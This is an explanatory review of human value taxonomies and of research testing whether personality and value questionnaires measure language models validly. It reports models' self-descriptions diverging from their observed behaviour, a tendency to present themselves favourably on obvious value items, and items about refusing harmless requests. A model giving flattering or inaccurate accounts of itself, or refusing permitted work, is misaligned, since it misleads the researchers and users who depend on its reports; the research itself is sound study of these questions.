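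Moral foundations and personal values match as broad groups, not category by category, and the match may not hold everywhere. Atari and colleagues did not find the division into individualizing and binding foundations in most of the 19 nations they surveyed. *How and When Do Personal Values Guide Our Attitudes and Sociality?*, a meta-analysis by Ronald Fischer's team at Victoria University of Wellington, used social attitudes to stand for the foundations. It found that attitudes linked to care and fairness belonged to the dimension that runs from self-focus to a focus on others, but that the links between attitudes and values depended on the context in which people lived.

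There is also indirect evidence that the seven cooperative morals overlap with the moral foundations. *Less Is Moral* describes a program that labels texts with the foundations. Its inputs include a dictionary-based score for each of the seven morals. Without those scores, the program did worse on kinds of text that it had not seen in training. On debate arguments, for example, its F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and is lowered by both missed and false labels, fell from 0.54 to 0.43. The seven morals therefore help predict the foundations, but one category can help predict another without having the same meaning.

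Few researchers have compared more than two lists at once. *An Empirical Comparison of Human Value Models* reports an attempt to compare seven, using answers from 271 psychology students at Cardiff University. The researchers had to drop four questionnaires. Reliability was at most 0.29 for Hofstede's scales, possibly because he designed them to compare countries rather than individuals. Reliability was no better for a test based on six types of person that the German philosopher Eduard Spranger described in 1921. The two parts of Inglehart's survey barely agreed, and the scores on Rokeach's were too closely interrelated to analyse.

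That left Schwartz's 57-item questionnaire, a task in which students divided points between themselves and a stranger, and a Brazilian questionnaire based on the psychologist Valdiney Gouveia's functional theory of values. *Guiding Actions and Expressing Needs* (Gouveia, Milfont and colleagues, 2015) classifies values by the goals they serve (personal, social, or "central", meaning compatible with both) and by whether they express a need to survive or to thrive. This gives six values, each measured by three marker words. In a sample of 5,176 Brazilian students, the central values lay between the personal and social ones on a map, and survival values lay apart from thriving values, as the theory predicts.

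The table shows which of Schwartz's nineteen values correlated most strongly with each of Gouveia's six among the Cardiff students.

| Gouveia's value | Goals and needs | Marker words | Closest Schwartz values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normative | Social, survival | Obedience, religiosity, tradition | Tradition 0.71, conformity to rules 0.47 |
| Promotion | Personal, survival | Power, prestige, success | Dominance 0.59, resources 0.54, achievement 0.54 |
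| Excitement | Personal, thriving | Emotion, pleasure, sexuality | Hedonism 0.56, stimulation 0.47 |
| Existence | Central, survival | Health, stability, survival | Personal security 0.47, achievement 0.38 |
| Interactive | Social, thriving | Affection, belonging, support | Achievement 0.44, caring 0.42 |
| Suprapersonal | Central, thriving | Beauty, knowledge, maturity | Achievement 0.37, universalism–concern 0.36 |

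Four of Gouveia's six categories have a clear counterpart in Schwartz's. The match between Gouveia's normative values and Schwartz's tradition is about as close as it could be, given the questionnaires' reliability. Unreliable scales can't correlate perfectly even if they measure the same thing, and the maximum is usually estimated as the square root of the product of their reliabilities. The highest reliability was 0.69 among Gouveia's scales and 0.87 among Schwartz's, so no pair can be expected to correlate above about 0.77.

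Gouveia's interactive values, such as affection, and suprapersonal values, such as beauty, have no single counterpart in the other list. Both correlate most highly with achievement, which has little to do with either. Some students probably rated everything highly, which would raise all the correlations. Gouveia's list, in turn, has no category for self-direction.

Schwartz's four higher-order groups were still visible on a two-dimensional map of all 25 values, but the fit was poor, with a Stress of 0.25. Adding a third dimension reduced Stress to 0.16. That dimension seemed to separate the two questionnaires, so some of the distance between similar values probably comes from how the questions are worded.

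The researchers also tested whether each list could predict students' mental health, how often they helped others and how they treated the environment. Once Schwartz's values were taken into account, adding Gouveia's did not significantly improve any of these predictions. This suggests that Gouveia's six values contain little that Schwartz's nineteen don't already cover, at least for these outcomes. But when the researchers used only the values that individually correlated with helping, Gouveia's suprapersonal values did improve the prediction of helping a little.

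### Starting from local words

A list of values that starts from a theory can miss whatever the theory doesn't predict. In the psycho-lexical approach, researchers instead collect a language's value words from a dictionary, assuming that people have words for the values they care about. They then ask people to rate the words and use factor analysis to group them. Boele de Raad and colleagues compared lists made this way in the Netherlands, Austria and Spain.

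Schwartz's reply, *Theory-driven versus lexical approaches to value structures* (2017), largely dismissed the problems they saw in starting from theory and pointed to links between their findings and the values in his theory. De Raad, Timmerman and colleagues answered him point by point in *The Psycho-Lexical Approach in Exploring the Field of Values* (2017), and disputed which approach covers values better. Word lists from Estonia and Austria suggest that each side is partly right, because their statistical structure is comparable to Schwartz's but they give more room to values specific to one culture. All of these lists come from Europe.

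*Integrating Turkish Work and Achievement Goals With Schwartz's Human Values* (Tevrüz, Turgut and Çinko, 2015) builds on earlier Turkish studies that started from open questions. Those studies asked 239 students and working people why people work, and 142 students and parents what it means to be successful. Several rounds of surveys reduced the answers to 23 descriptions of people, such as someone who wants to set up a proper family. Tevrüz and colleagues then gave these descriptions to 593 students in Istanbul, along with one item for each of Schwartz's ten values.

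On a map of the Turkish items alone, four regions appeared that resembled Schwartz's higher-order values. When the researchers added his ten items, these fell in the predicted order. But there were three differences from his theory:

- None of the Turkish items corresponded to universalism, although protecting the environment and contributing to society were among them.
- The region for openness to change contained an additional type of value.
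- Openness and conservation did not conflict, and the students gave them similar priority.

The absence of universalism is weak evidence about Turkish values, because people explaining why they work have little reason to mention tolerance or strangers. It is harder to explain the lack of conflict by the questions alone, but that result comes from students in one city and rests on a single item for each of Schwartz's values.

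The German scale from the Mannheim survey, which suggested peace of mind as an additional value, shows how much the number of categories depends on the method. Expert raters agreed on where to place 33 of its 37 items when they used Schwartz's ten values plus religion and peace of mind. On a joint map, most categories from the German scale lay close to Schwartz's categories of the same name. Security was an exception, because the German items covered health and security in general, while Schwartz's covered safe surroundings and social order.

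The sociologists who developed the German scale had expected three broad groups of values: security and convention, creativity and engagement, and hedonism and materialism. When they extracted three factors from answers to Schwartz's questionnaire, they got those three groups. With four factors, they got his four higher-order values. Statistical tests favoured four or five factors, but the answers fit either theory's categories fairly well.

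All of these studies used students or residents of cities. Purzycki, Pisor and colleagues, in *The cognitive and cultural foundations of moral behavior*, worked with over 600 people at eight field sites, including foragers, herders, small-scale farmers and people who depend entirely on markets. They used free lists, asking people to name whatever came to mind about what makes someone a good or a bad person in each place. People who mentioned honesty or dishonesty were slightly more likely to follow the rules in a game designed to detect dishonest favouritism.

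Honesty has no category of its own in any of the four taxonomies. Schwartz counts it as part of benevolence, and Curry and colleagues found it in ethnographies but did not code it. Its appearance in free lists is good reason to think the moral taxonomies omit something common.

Even with free lists, someone has to decide whether "shares meat" and "is generous" are the same answer. This kind of judgement seems possible across countries. People in different countries think of different behaviours as typical of the same value, but in a study of 677 people, participants could match such behaviours to values even when only people in another country had named the behaviour.

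### How independent are the lists?

Similar categories are good evidence of something universal only if the people who proposed them worked independently, and many did not. Schwartz's first version sorted Rokeach's 36 values into seven or eight types. According to the reference article *Moral foundations theory*, Haidt and his colleagues built on Shweder's work, so the match between Shweder's divinity and their purity is weak evidence. Gouveia drew on Maslow's theory of needs, as Inglehart had, and took his marker words from earlier questionnaires. Schwartz has argued that Gouveia's theory isn't distinct from his own.

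This also weakens an argument from earlier in the debate about the circle. Rudnev and colleagues cited research on Brazilian physicians as support from a different instrument, but that instrument was based on Gouveia's theory. Its questions are different, but many of its ideas about what counts as a value come from the same sources.

Researchers who start from local words also know the existing lists of values. *The development of a glossary of contemporary Chinese values* opens with the categories of Rokeach, Schwartz and the World Values Survey. Knowing these categories may influence how researchers group and name words, though it does not determine which words they find.

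The four main taxonomies therefore provide about three separate lines of evidence: Schwartz's, Curry's, and one shared by Shweder's and Haidt's. Curry's starting point was the most distinct, but Haidt's moral foundations were already well known when Curry and his colleagues published their list, and both theories rely on evolutionary explanations of cooperation. Because the three lines used such different material, their agreement on care, loyalty, authority and fair shares is still fairly good evidence that these concerns are widespread, but it is poor evidence for any particular way of dividing them into categories.

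Borrowing can't explain the categories that turn up in several places but are missing from the best-known lists. Four of Spranger's six types overlap with achievement, power, tradition and benevolence, but the other two, a person who seeks knowledge and one who seeks beauty, have no clear counterpart among Schwartz's values. Knowledge appears again in Gouveia's suprapersonal values and in the Turkish answers about work and success. Schwartz's closest value to it is self-direction of thought, the freedom to develop one's own ideas, but a person can want to know things without caring much about that freedom.

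Family is a similar case. Curry derived it from genetics, and the Turkish researchers found it as a cluster of items about marriage, children and an orderly life. Haidt has no foundation for it, and Schwartz includes it in benevolence. But on the map of the Turkish items, the family cluster lay within the region that corresponds to conservation. If that holds more widely, devotion to family could express either care or respect for convention, and a single benevolence score would not distinguish the two.

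## Can a questionnaire written for people measure a language model's values?

The questionnaires behind these taxonomies were written for people, but researchers now also give them to language models because this is quick and produces scores on familiar scales. The scores describe a model's values only if its answers depend on the content of the items and match what the model writes for its users. Recent studies give reasons to doubt that either condition holds.

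### Who is the respondent?

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, after assigning a probability to every possible next token. Researchers give a model a questionnaire by writing prompts that each contain an item, the answer scale and an instruction to reply with one of the options. In *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior*, Song, Choi and colleagues (2025) gave the PVQ to eight open models, whose parameters anyone can download. They presented each item twice, with the scale running in opposite directions. Averaging the two answers cancels any preference for the option listed first.

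A model's temperature setting controls how randomly it chooses tokens. At zero, it always takes the most probable token, so the same prompt should give the same answer. At higher settings, answers vary, and researchers average over many runs. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, gave every model each of 300 items 30 times at a temperature of 1.

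Researchers who give a questionnaire to language models have to decide what counts as one respondent, whereas with people each completed questionnaire is one respondent. Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, treated each of 56 models as one respondent. Contreras analysed separate runs but weighted them so that each model counted once, because runs of the same model are not independent. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026), in *Plausible but Not Valid*, had each of 37 models answer as 100 different people and treated each assigned persona as a respondent.

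Whether each respondent is a model, a run or a persona determines what the statistics mean, because tests of a questionnaire look at how respondents differ. Models differ because of their training, runs differ by chance, and personas differ because of the descriptions in the prompt. Sühr and colleagues point out that researchers have not agreed on the right unit and can't calibrate a test without defining the population it is for. That population is hard to define. One public leaderboard listed about 4,500 models, many of them built from a few pre-trained ones.

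A value score also doesn't have to mean that a model has feelings or convictions. *Large language model psychometrics* (Ye, Jin and colleagues, 2025) uses terms such as "values" only for systematic patterns in what a model writes. By that definition, a PVQ score is a prediction about the model's other output, which researchers can check.

### Telling a trait from a habit

Many personality questionnaires mix forward items, where a high rating raises the score, with reverse items, where a high rating lowers it. For neuroticism, the tendency to worry and get upset, "I worry about things" is a forward item and "I keep my cool" is a reverse one. Meyer and colleagues used such items to separate a respondent's trait from response bias, a tendency to give high or low ratings whatever the item says. If F is the average rating of the forward items, R the average rating of the reverse items and m the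 midpoint of the scale, then

trait = m + (F − R)/2

bias = (F + R)/2 − m

Suppose two people and two models each rate these two items from 1 to 5, so that the midpoint is 3.

| Respondent | "I worry about things" (F) | "I keep my cool" (R) | Trait | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anxious person | 4 | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| Calm person | 2 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Model A | 4 | 4 | 3 | +1 |
| Model B | 2 | 2 | 3 | −1 |

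The two people differ in neuroticism, while the two models differ only in how high they rate items. On a questionnaire with only the first item, Model A would look as anxious as the anxious person, and Model B as calm as the calm one.

In a large sample, the correlation between F and R shows which kind of difference is greater. Let T be the variance of the trait across respondents and B the variance of the bias. Leaving out random noise, the correlation is

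r = (B − T) / (B + T)

The correlation r is negative when respondents differ mostly in the trait and positive when they differ mostly in bias. Bias accounts for a share (1 + r)/2 of the differences between respondents.

Meyer and colleagues applied this test to a 300-item personality questionnaire, using existing answers from 20,993 people. They tested 46 open models and 10 proprietary ones from companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. They presented each item to each model in a new chat, at a temperature of zero.

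| Trait | Correlation of F and R, people | Correlation of F and R, models |
|---|---|---|
| Openness | −0.73 | +0.73 |
| Conscientiousness | −0.74 | +0.64 |
| Extraversion | −0.75 | +0.81 |
| Agreeableness | −0.69 | +0.61 |
| Neuroticism | −0.82 | +0.68 |

For neuroticism, these correlations mean that bias accounts for 9% of the differences between people and 84% of the differences between models. Across the five traits, the share is 9–16% for people and 81–90% for models. Five models gave the same number for every item, but leaving them out lowered the correlations only to +0.55 to +0.74. Models sometimes misread negative words such as "not", but dropping the reverse items that contained them made little difference.

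These results rule out measurement invariance between people and models for this questionnaire. Forward and reverse items correlate negatively among people but positively among models, so no single set of loadings can fit both groups.

The 81–90% figure describes differences between models, not how much of any one answer is bias. The share due to traits would also be small if developers had trained all their models to have the same personality. But then the models should have a similar, distinctive profile, such as high agreeableness and low neuroticism. Instead, they clustered near the midpoint on all five traits.

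### Reliable for the wrong reason

Researchers often defend using a questionnaire on models by reporting that it is reliable. Response bias alone can produce this reliability, since a model that rates everything highly will rate all the items on a trait highly.

To see how much this matters, Meyer and colleagues added 24 measures of risk attitudes that 1,507 people had completed in an earlier study. Some were questionnaires and others were tasks, such as choosing between lotteries. In the tasks, a model can habitually pick option B whether or not B is the risky choice.

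Across all 29 measures, the models answered less consistently when a measure had more reverse items, with a correlation of −0.95, compared with −0.41 among people. On measures with few or no reverse items, Cronbach's alpha for the models ranged from 0.85 to 0.96, which would normally count as good to excellent. On balanced measures, it fell to around zero or below.

Larger open models were slightly less biased than smaller ones, but the difference was not significant. The average bias was 0.23 for proprietary models and 0.48 for open ones, compared with 0.09 for the average person. Ten proprietary models are too few to show whether the bias will disappear as models improve. The open models had at most 70 billion parameters, so the results mostly describe fairly small systems.

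The bias also differs from the agreement bias familiar from surveys of people, since some models leaned towards high ratings and others towards low ones. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (Braun, 2025) tested for agreement bias by asking five models the same questions about legal texts in several forms. In English, GPT-4o chose the second of two options 1,265 times out of 3,394. When asked the same questions in yes/no form, it gave the equivalent answer, "no", 2,145 times. The other four models also shifted towards "no".

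Braun concludes that the models tend to answer "no" whatever "no" means, but the counts fit a bias towards disagreeing with the statement at least as well. When asked whether it *disagreed* with the statement, GPT-4o answered "no" only 1,476 times, but matching its original choices would have required 2,129. All five models also rejected the statement more often under every yes/no wording than in the neutral version. This pattern was not consistent in German or Polish. Under either reading, corrections designed for people who tend to agree may not suit models.

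### Does centring remove the bias from value scores?

Meyer and colleagues tested personality and risk, but their results also matter for value questionnaires. On both the PVQ and the MFQ-2, a habit of giving high ratings raises every score, and neither questionnaire has reverse-scored items that would reveal it.

Centring removes a bias that adds the same amount to every answer, so published PVQ scores for models are more trustworthy if the researchers centred them. But ratings can't go past the ends of the scale, so the bias may not be the same for every item. Suppose a model's unbiased ratings would average 5.5 for benevolence and 2.5 for power on the PVQ's six-point scale. A bias of +1 would raise power to 3.5 but benevolence only to 6. After centring, the gap between them would be 2.5 points instead of 3.

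Reverse items don't prevent every misreading either. Sühr and colleagues note that a model which always gives the same answer can look ordinary once researchers have scored the reverse items. On a five-point scale with equal numbers of forward and reverse items, a model that always answers 4 gets an average of exactly 3. People's averages on a standard personality questionnaire range from 2.89 to 3.66, so the model could be reported as having a human-like personality even though its answers contain no information about personality. With centring, the same model would score 0 on every value, which makes the lack of a profile easier to see.

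Centring also cannot correct for a tendency to give answers that sound good. It is fairly obvious which value each PVQ item measures. When Song and colleagues asked models whether an item measured a given value, the models' average F1 score was 0.69 for the 40-item PVQ but 0.09 for responses to real users' questions. Models also tended to score high on benevolence and universalism and low on power, which would be expected if training had taught them to present themselves as helpful and harmless.

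Song and colleagues then rewrote the items to make the values less obvious. The value an item belonged to explained 53% of the variation in a model's answers on the original PVQ and 43% on the rewritten version, a drop that was not statistically significant. Comparing models before and after instruction tuning, the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant, gave clearer evidence. Tuning raised the figure from 42% to 61% on the original items but left it at 45% on the rewritten ones.

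People can also tell that an item about caring for nature measures concern for nature. The item's usefulness as a measure depends on whether the answer predicts anything else.

### Do models write what their scores suggest?

Song and colleagues compared PVQ scores with ordinary output using a collection of 520 responses to 104 questions, most of them taken from conversations with chatbots, advice columns and Reddit. Han, Choi and colleagues (2025) built this collection in *Value Portrait*. They asked 681 people how similar each response was to their own thoughts, and linked a response to benevolence, for example, if people with high benevolence scores on the PVQ tended to identify with it.

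Song and colleagues calculated how likely each model was to write each response, then averaged these probabilities for each value to get a second value profile. The 40-item and 21-item versions of the PVQ ranked a model's ten values similarly, with an average correlation of 0.74. The correlation between either version and the response-based profile was only about 0.3. For individual models, it ranged from −0.11 to 0.72.

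Some of this gap may come from errors in the links between responses and values. Han and colleagues tested 520 responses against ten values and counted a link if the correlation was above 0.3 in either direction. With about 46 raters for each response, unrelated ratings pass that threshold about 4% of the time, so chance alone would produce roughly 220 of the 549 links they found.

The links between responses and values did hold for people. Song and colleagues tested the links on participants whose answers had not helped to create them, and these participants identified more with responses that matched their own PVQ scores. In the models' probabilities, however, responses linked to the same value were about as scattered as random groups. The method covers only responses that another model, GPT-4o, had already written, so it can't show which values a model expresses when it writes freely.

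Models may fail human questionnaires simply because the items are about parties and feelings. To address this objection, Contreras wrote 300 items about things chatbots do, such as refusing harmless requests or adding disclaimers. About half of the direct items were reverse-worded. Answers from 25 models formed five consistent groups: responsiveness, deference, guardedness, boldness and verbosity. He then collected 2,500 replies to everyday prompts and had 151 people rate a sample of them for the same five traits.

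Across models, self-descriptions and human ratings had an average correlation of 0.09. The human ratings contained some signal, since they correlated at 0.51 with ratings by other language models. Human ratings were most reliable for guardedness, yet their correlation with self-descriptions on that trait was −0.14. Claude Opus 4.6 described itself as far less guarded than the average model, but people rated it as slightly more guarded than average. Verbosity had the highest correlation, 0.40, but with 25 models even that could be due to chance.

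Song and colleagues compared the order of ten values within each model, while Contreras compared the order of models on each trait. A questionnaire could succeed at one comparison and fail at the other, but self-report did badly at both in these studies.

Contreras also found that using language models to check a model's self-description can be misleading. For responsiveness, the self-description correlated at 0.53 with ratings by language models but at only 0.18 with ratings by people, so a researcher who relied on the language models would have concluded that self-description works.

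### Answering as someone else

Some researchers want to know how well a model can stand in for people of a particular age, country or job, rather than what its own values are. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė tested this with a 68-item survey about work that 263 Lithuanian employees had answered. They gave each model the profiles of 100 of these employees, including age, education and role, and had it answer the survey as each person.

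On a scale from 0 to 1 for similarity to the human data, the best model scored 0.81, while the real answers of the same 100 employees scored 0.89. A statistical method scored 0.82 without using the items' wording. It used the answers of the other 163 employees to reproduce how often people chose each option and how items correlated.

The models' answers stayed too close to the middle of the scale. A persona's answers varied by 0.79 points on average, compared with 1.19 for a real person. A simple program could distinguish almost any model's answers from human ones. Averaging the answers of all 37 models gave a lower score than any single model did, because it removed the differences between individuals.

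Agreement bias was small in this study, and forward and reverse items correlated negatively, as they do among people. This is consistent with Meyer and colleagues' findings, because the respondents here were personas. If a model adds one point to every answer whichever persona it plays, the bias is the same for all its respondents and can't create a correlation between items. The bias shows up only when researchers compare models. Answers from 100 personas played by one model can therefore be more coherent than answers from a population of models.

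Those surveys were about work, but Song and colleagues found something similar with values. They gave models personas, such as an elderly person or a left-wing voter, and compared the resulting changes in PVQ scores with differences between real groups in the European Social Survey. On a scale from −1 (opposite changes) to 1 (the same pattern), the average match was 0.60 for the 40-item PVQ but −0.03 for the models' probabilities of writing the responses to users' questions. The personas changed the models' questionnaire answers much as stereotypes would suggest, but did not change their likely responses to users in the same way.

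### Abandon, repair or validate?

Sühr and colleagues want researchers to stop using human tests on AI and develop new tests of traits that make sense for AI. Psychologists choose a test's items and interpret its scores by studying a particular group of people, so they wouldn't use a university entrance exam to assess young children. Sühr and colleagues consider measurement invariance between people and models a precondition for comparing them. They accept that ranking models on shared tasks has driven progress, as long as nobody treats the rank as a measurement of a human trait.

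The case against comparing a model's scores directly with human averages is strong. But Contreras's results suggest that writing new items is not enough, because a questionnaire about chatbot behaviour had the same problem. The problem seems to come from asking models to describe themselves, as well as from using vocabulary taken from questionnaires for people.

In *Value Portrait*, Han and colleagues tried to fix the questionnaire by keeping Schwartz's values but replacing his abstract descriptions with real questions and responses. To reduce the effect of wording, they used six prompts, three of them with the answer options in reverse order, and centred the scores. Across 44 models, benevolence, security and self-direction tended to rank high, and power, achievement and tradition low.

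They still asked models to rate how similar a response was to the models' "own thoughts", so the scores are self-reports. Cronbach's alpha ranged from 0.76 to 0.96, but for each value they kept only items that people with that value tended to endorse, which left no reverse items. The high alphas are therefore weak evidence, since response bias could have produced them.

As another repair, Meyer and colleagues propose balancing forward and reverse items or modelling the bias explicitly. They also suggest reversing the answer scale on half the items, which would be much easier than writing new ones, though nobody has tested it yet. Either change would remove a source of false differences between models, but neither would make a model's answers match its behaviour.

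Checking scores against behaviour is the most demanding option, and researchers who do it may no longer need the questionnaire. The questionnaire would still save work if they could validate it on some models and then trust it for others, but the results so far do not support that. Song and colleagues found that the differences between PVQ scores and response-based profiles varied from model to model, so no single correction would work for all of them. Only two values differed in the same direction in all eight models. Hedonism ranked lower in what the models were likely to write than in their PVQ answers, and power ranked higher.

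## Do language models organise values as people do?

A questionnaire can mismeasure how much a model cares about each value and still show how its values relate to one another. If models organise values as the circle predicts, answers that favour tradition should tend to come with answers that favour conformity and play down stimulation.

Testing whether language models organise values as people do requires respondents who differ from one another. Researchers have varied the prompt, repeated the same prompt, compared different models, or examined the numbers inside the model instead of its answers. The results depend heavily on the method.

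### Telling a model what to value

Rozen, Bezalel and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLMs Have Consistent Values?*, gave the 57-item PVQ to six models, 300 times with each of five prompts. One prompt contained only the usual instructions. The other four asked the model to answer as a person with a certain name, as someone of a certain age, gender, job and hobby, as a character the model had invented, or as someone who prizes one particular value, a method called value anchoring. The anchors were phrases from a different questionnaire, such as "obeying all rules and laws".

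For each model and prompt, they drew a map of the nineteen values and rotated it to fit the pooled human map from Schwartz and Cieciuch's 49 groups. The table shows the remaining misfit at a temperature of 0.7. A misfit of 0 would be a perfect match.

| Model | Plain | Name | Demographic details | Character sketch | Value anchor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.88 | 0.28 | 0.74 | 0.22 | 0.22 |
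| Gemini Pro | 0.69 | 0.57 | 0.75 | 0.28 | 0.11 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.47 | 0.58 | 0.16 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.22 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.82 | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.32 | 0.11 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.64 | 0.19 | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.17 |

With the plain prompt, the models either gave nearly the same answers every time or answered items for the same value inconsistently. Rozen and colleagues conclude that researchers can't treat a model as an individual with coherent priorities. With value anchors, all six models came close to the human map. That map is an average, and the circle flattens in poorer countries, so a close match doesn't mean a model resembles people everywhere.

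To find out why anchoring works, Rozen and colleagues lined up the answers by the anchored value. That value scored highest, its neighbours on the circle scored nearly as high, and scores fell with distance to their lowest on the opposite side. The scores followed a curve resembling a sine wave in every model except Gemma 2 9B.

A curve like this is enough to produce a circle. In the next table, a model answers as six invented people, each of whom cares most about one value. For each person, it rates that value 6, its neighbours 5, values two steps away 3 and the opposite value 2.

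| Value the person prizes | Stimulation | Achievement | Power | Tradition | Benevolence | Universalism |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stimulation | 6 | 5 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Achievement | 5 | 6 | 5 | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Power | 3 | 5 | 6 | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| Tradition | 2 | 3 | 5 | 6 | 5 | 3 |
| Benevolence | 3 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 6 | 5 |
| Universalism | 5 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 6 |

Across the six people, neighbouring values correlate at 0.5, values two steps apart at −0.5 and opposite values at −1, so the map is a regular hexagon. More generally, for any number of evenly spaced values, if the rating of value i follows cos(θᵢ − θₐ), where θ is a value's angle on the circle and a is the anchored value, then values i and j correlate at exactly cos(θᵢ − θⱼ).

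The prompt mentions only one value, so anchoring shows that the model can infer the rest of a person's priorities from one of them. But the researchers chose the value in each prompt, so the resulting circle describes the people the model was imitating, not the model itself.

### Where could the pattern come from?

These models' training data probably include Schwartz's papers, so the models may be reproducing his theory. They may also have learned from ordinary writing that devout people tend to be cautious, or they may rely on similar wording across the items.

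Pellert, Lechner and colleagues (2025), in *Neural network embeddings recover value dimensions from psychometric survey items*, tested how closely the wording of survey items alone can reproduce the relationships between human values. They computed an embedding, a list of numbers that represents a text's meaning, for each of the 57 PVQ items and compared the embeddings, without collecting any answers. At first almost every pair looked similar because all the items share the same phrasing. They then subtracted the average embedding from each item's embedding, much as centring subtracts a respondent's average rating. The remaining similarities explained 55% of the variance in the similarities between the nineteen values in human data, and the resulting map resembled the pooled human one.

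A model could produce a recognisable circle of values just by giving high ratings to items that sound like the value it was told to prefer. This is less of a problem for the human evidence because, although people also respond to what the items mean, nobody tells them which values to prefer.

In a follow-up study, *Teaching Values to Machines*, Yehudai, Rozen and Gera (2026) tested whether the pattern extends beyond value items. They gave seven other models prompts based on Schwartz's definitions of the ten values. On a scale where 100 means a map identical to people's, the models scored between 71 and 88. Mixing in answers from runs with no assigned value, to represent the many people who have no single dominant value, raised the average from 79 to 83.

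They also gave the models five questionnaires on giving to charity, helping others, personality and everyday behaviour, then compared how values correlated with behaviour in the models and in human studies. The two patterns of correlations matched at 0.59 on average. The match fell to 0.42 when the prompt contained a completed PVQ instead of naming a value, although some models did use the completed questionnaire. So the models were better at working from a named value than at inferring priorities from 40 ratings.

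None of this shows whether the pattern reflects knowledge of the theory or knowledge of people, because the human studies used as the standard may also be in the training data. Rozen and colleagues suggest comparing versions of a model saved at different points in training, which would show whether the pattern comes from the initial training on large amounts of text or from instruction tuning.

### Sorting 140 statements

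Researchers using Q methodology study viewpoints by asking people to sort statements into columns of fixed sizes, from lowest to highest priority. Nobody can rate everything highly, so agreement bias has no effect. *Beyond Value Benchmarks* (Zheng, Ren and colleagues, 2026) used this method to compare people with language models.

Researchers wrote 140 moral statements and assigned each to one of Schwartz's nineteen values. Thirty-five people living in 22 countries sorted the statements into nine columns, with eight in each of the two outermost columns and 28 in the middle one. Twelve models from the GPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Qwen families ranked the same statements from 1 to 140, and a program cut each ranking into the same nine columns. Each model ranked them ten times at each of two temperatures, giving 240 sorts.

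Zheng and colleagues then looked for groups of people who had sorted the statements in similar ways, and found three viewpoints, which they named empathic protection (22 people), civic decency (8), and liberty and accountability (5). Each viewpoint has a typical sort, and a statement's positions in these three sorts are its coordinates on the human map. For each model, the researchers extracted the three main patterns of variation among the ten sorts it made at one temperature, which gave each statement three coordinates on that model's map.

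The maps were compared using two measures. Procrustes similarity (φ) is the correlation between the maps' coordinates after one map is rotated to fit the other as closely as possible. The second measure, ρ, needs no rotation and measures how similarly the two maps rank all 9,730 pairs of statements by distance. Both measures equal 1 for identical arrangements and are close to 0 for unrelated ones, though φ tends to be slightly above 0 because the rotation always favours a match.

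The table shows results for some of the models at a temperature of 0. Stability is the average correlation between two sorts by the same model.

| Model | Stability | φ | ρ |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 0.47 | 0.37 | 0.11 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.60 | 0.37 | 0.18 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.73 | 0.19 | 0.03 |
| Qwen3-Max | 0.80 | 0.24 | 0.12 |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 1.00 | 0.07 | −0.03 |
| Qwen3-32B | 1.00 | Undefined | Undefined |

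The best scores of any model were about 0.37 for φ and 0.18 for ρ. A φ of 0.37 means the two sets of coordinates share only about 14% of their variance. Zheng and colleagues point out that a model can be very stable and still unlike people, as Gemini-2.5-Pro was.

But the design doesn't support a conclusion about human and model values, because the human map reflects differences between people, while each model's map reflects differences between reruns of one model. Suppose that in every run a model puts two statements about protecting children at the top and one about seeking status at the bottom. On a human map, the first two would be close together and far from the third. On the model's map, all three could be in the same place because their positions don't change between runs.

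A model that always gives the same sort has no map, which is why Qwen3-32B has no score. If a model's sorts vary only a little, its map reflects whatever small changes happened to occur. More consistent models should therefore score lower, and they seem to. Across the nine models that received a φ at temperature 0, stability and φ correlate at about −0.8. With so few models this is only suggestive, but it would fit with φ partly measuring how much a model's answers fluctuate.

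Zheng and colleagues also made a simpler comparison that avoids this problem, by correlating each model's average sort with the three human viewpoints. Models' correlations with their closest viewpoint had a median of 0.14 and a maximum of 0.33, which suggests that the models' priorities differ from those of the 35 people. But the sorts also depended on the wording of the prompt. GPT-5.1's average sorts from the original and rephrased prompts correlated at only 0.10 at one temperature and 0.30 at the other. Ranking 140 statements in one reply is hard, and much of the order may be arbitrary.

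The statements cover the circle very unevenly. Of the 140, 42 express concern for the welfare of all people, two are about dominance, one is about hedonism, and none are about stimulation, control of resources or humility. Even with a better way of drawing the maps, the study could hardly show whether models treat power and universalism as opposing values.

### Models as respondents

The closest parallel to a survey of people would be to treat each model as one respondent. Plisiecki, Siudaj and colleagues (2026), in *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses*, gave 50 models 45 questionnaires on personality, values, emotions and other topics. They reduced each questionnaire to one score per model and looked for patterns across the scores. One component explained 47.1% of the differences between models, and the next explained 12.0%.

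They call the main component the Pinocchio dimension because it seems to reflect how readily a model claims an inner life. When they asked the models to answer as a typical human, the models disagreed less about many items, such as those on mental imagery and inner speech. A score based mainly on the items with the largest drop in disagreement had a correlation of 0.86 with the component. Three raters who didn't know the hypothesis judged what agreeing with each item would imply about a person. Models that scored high on the component tended to agree more with items about inner experience and less with items that make a person look good. The ratings explained only 22% of the differences between items, which leaves much of the component unexplained. Because the component measures what models claim, it is no evidence about whether they have experiences.

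The study used one score per questionnaire, so it couldn't show whether the values within a questionnaire form a circle. But it suggests that two models' value scores may differ for reasons that have little to do with values.

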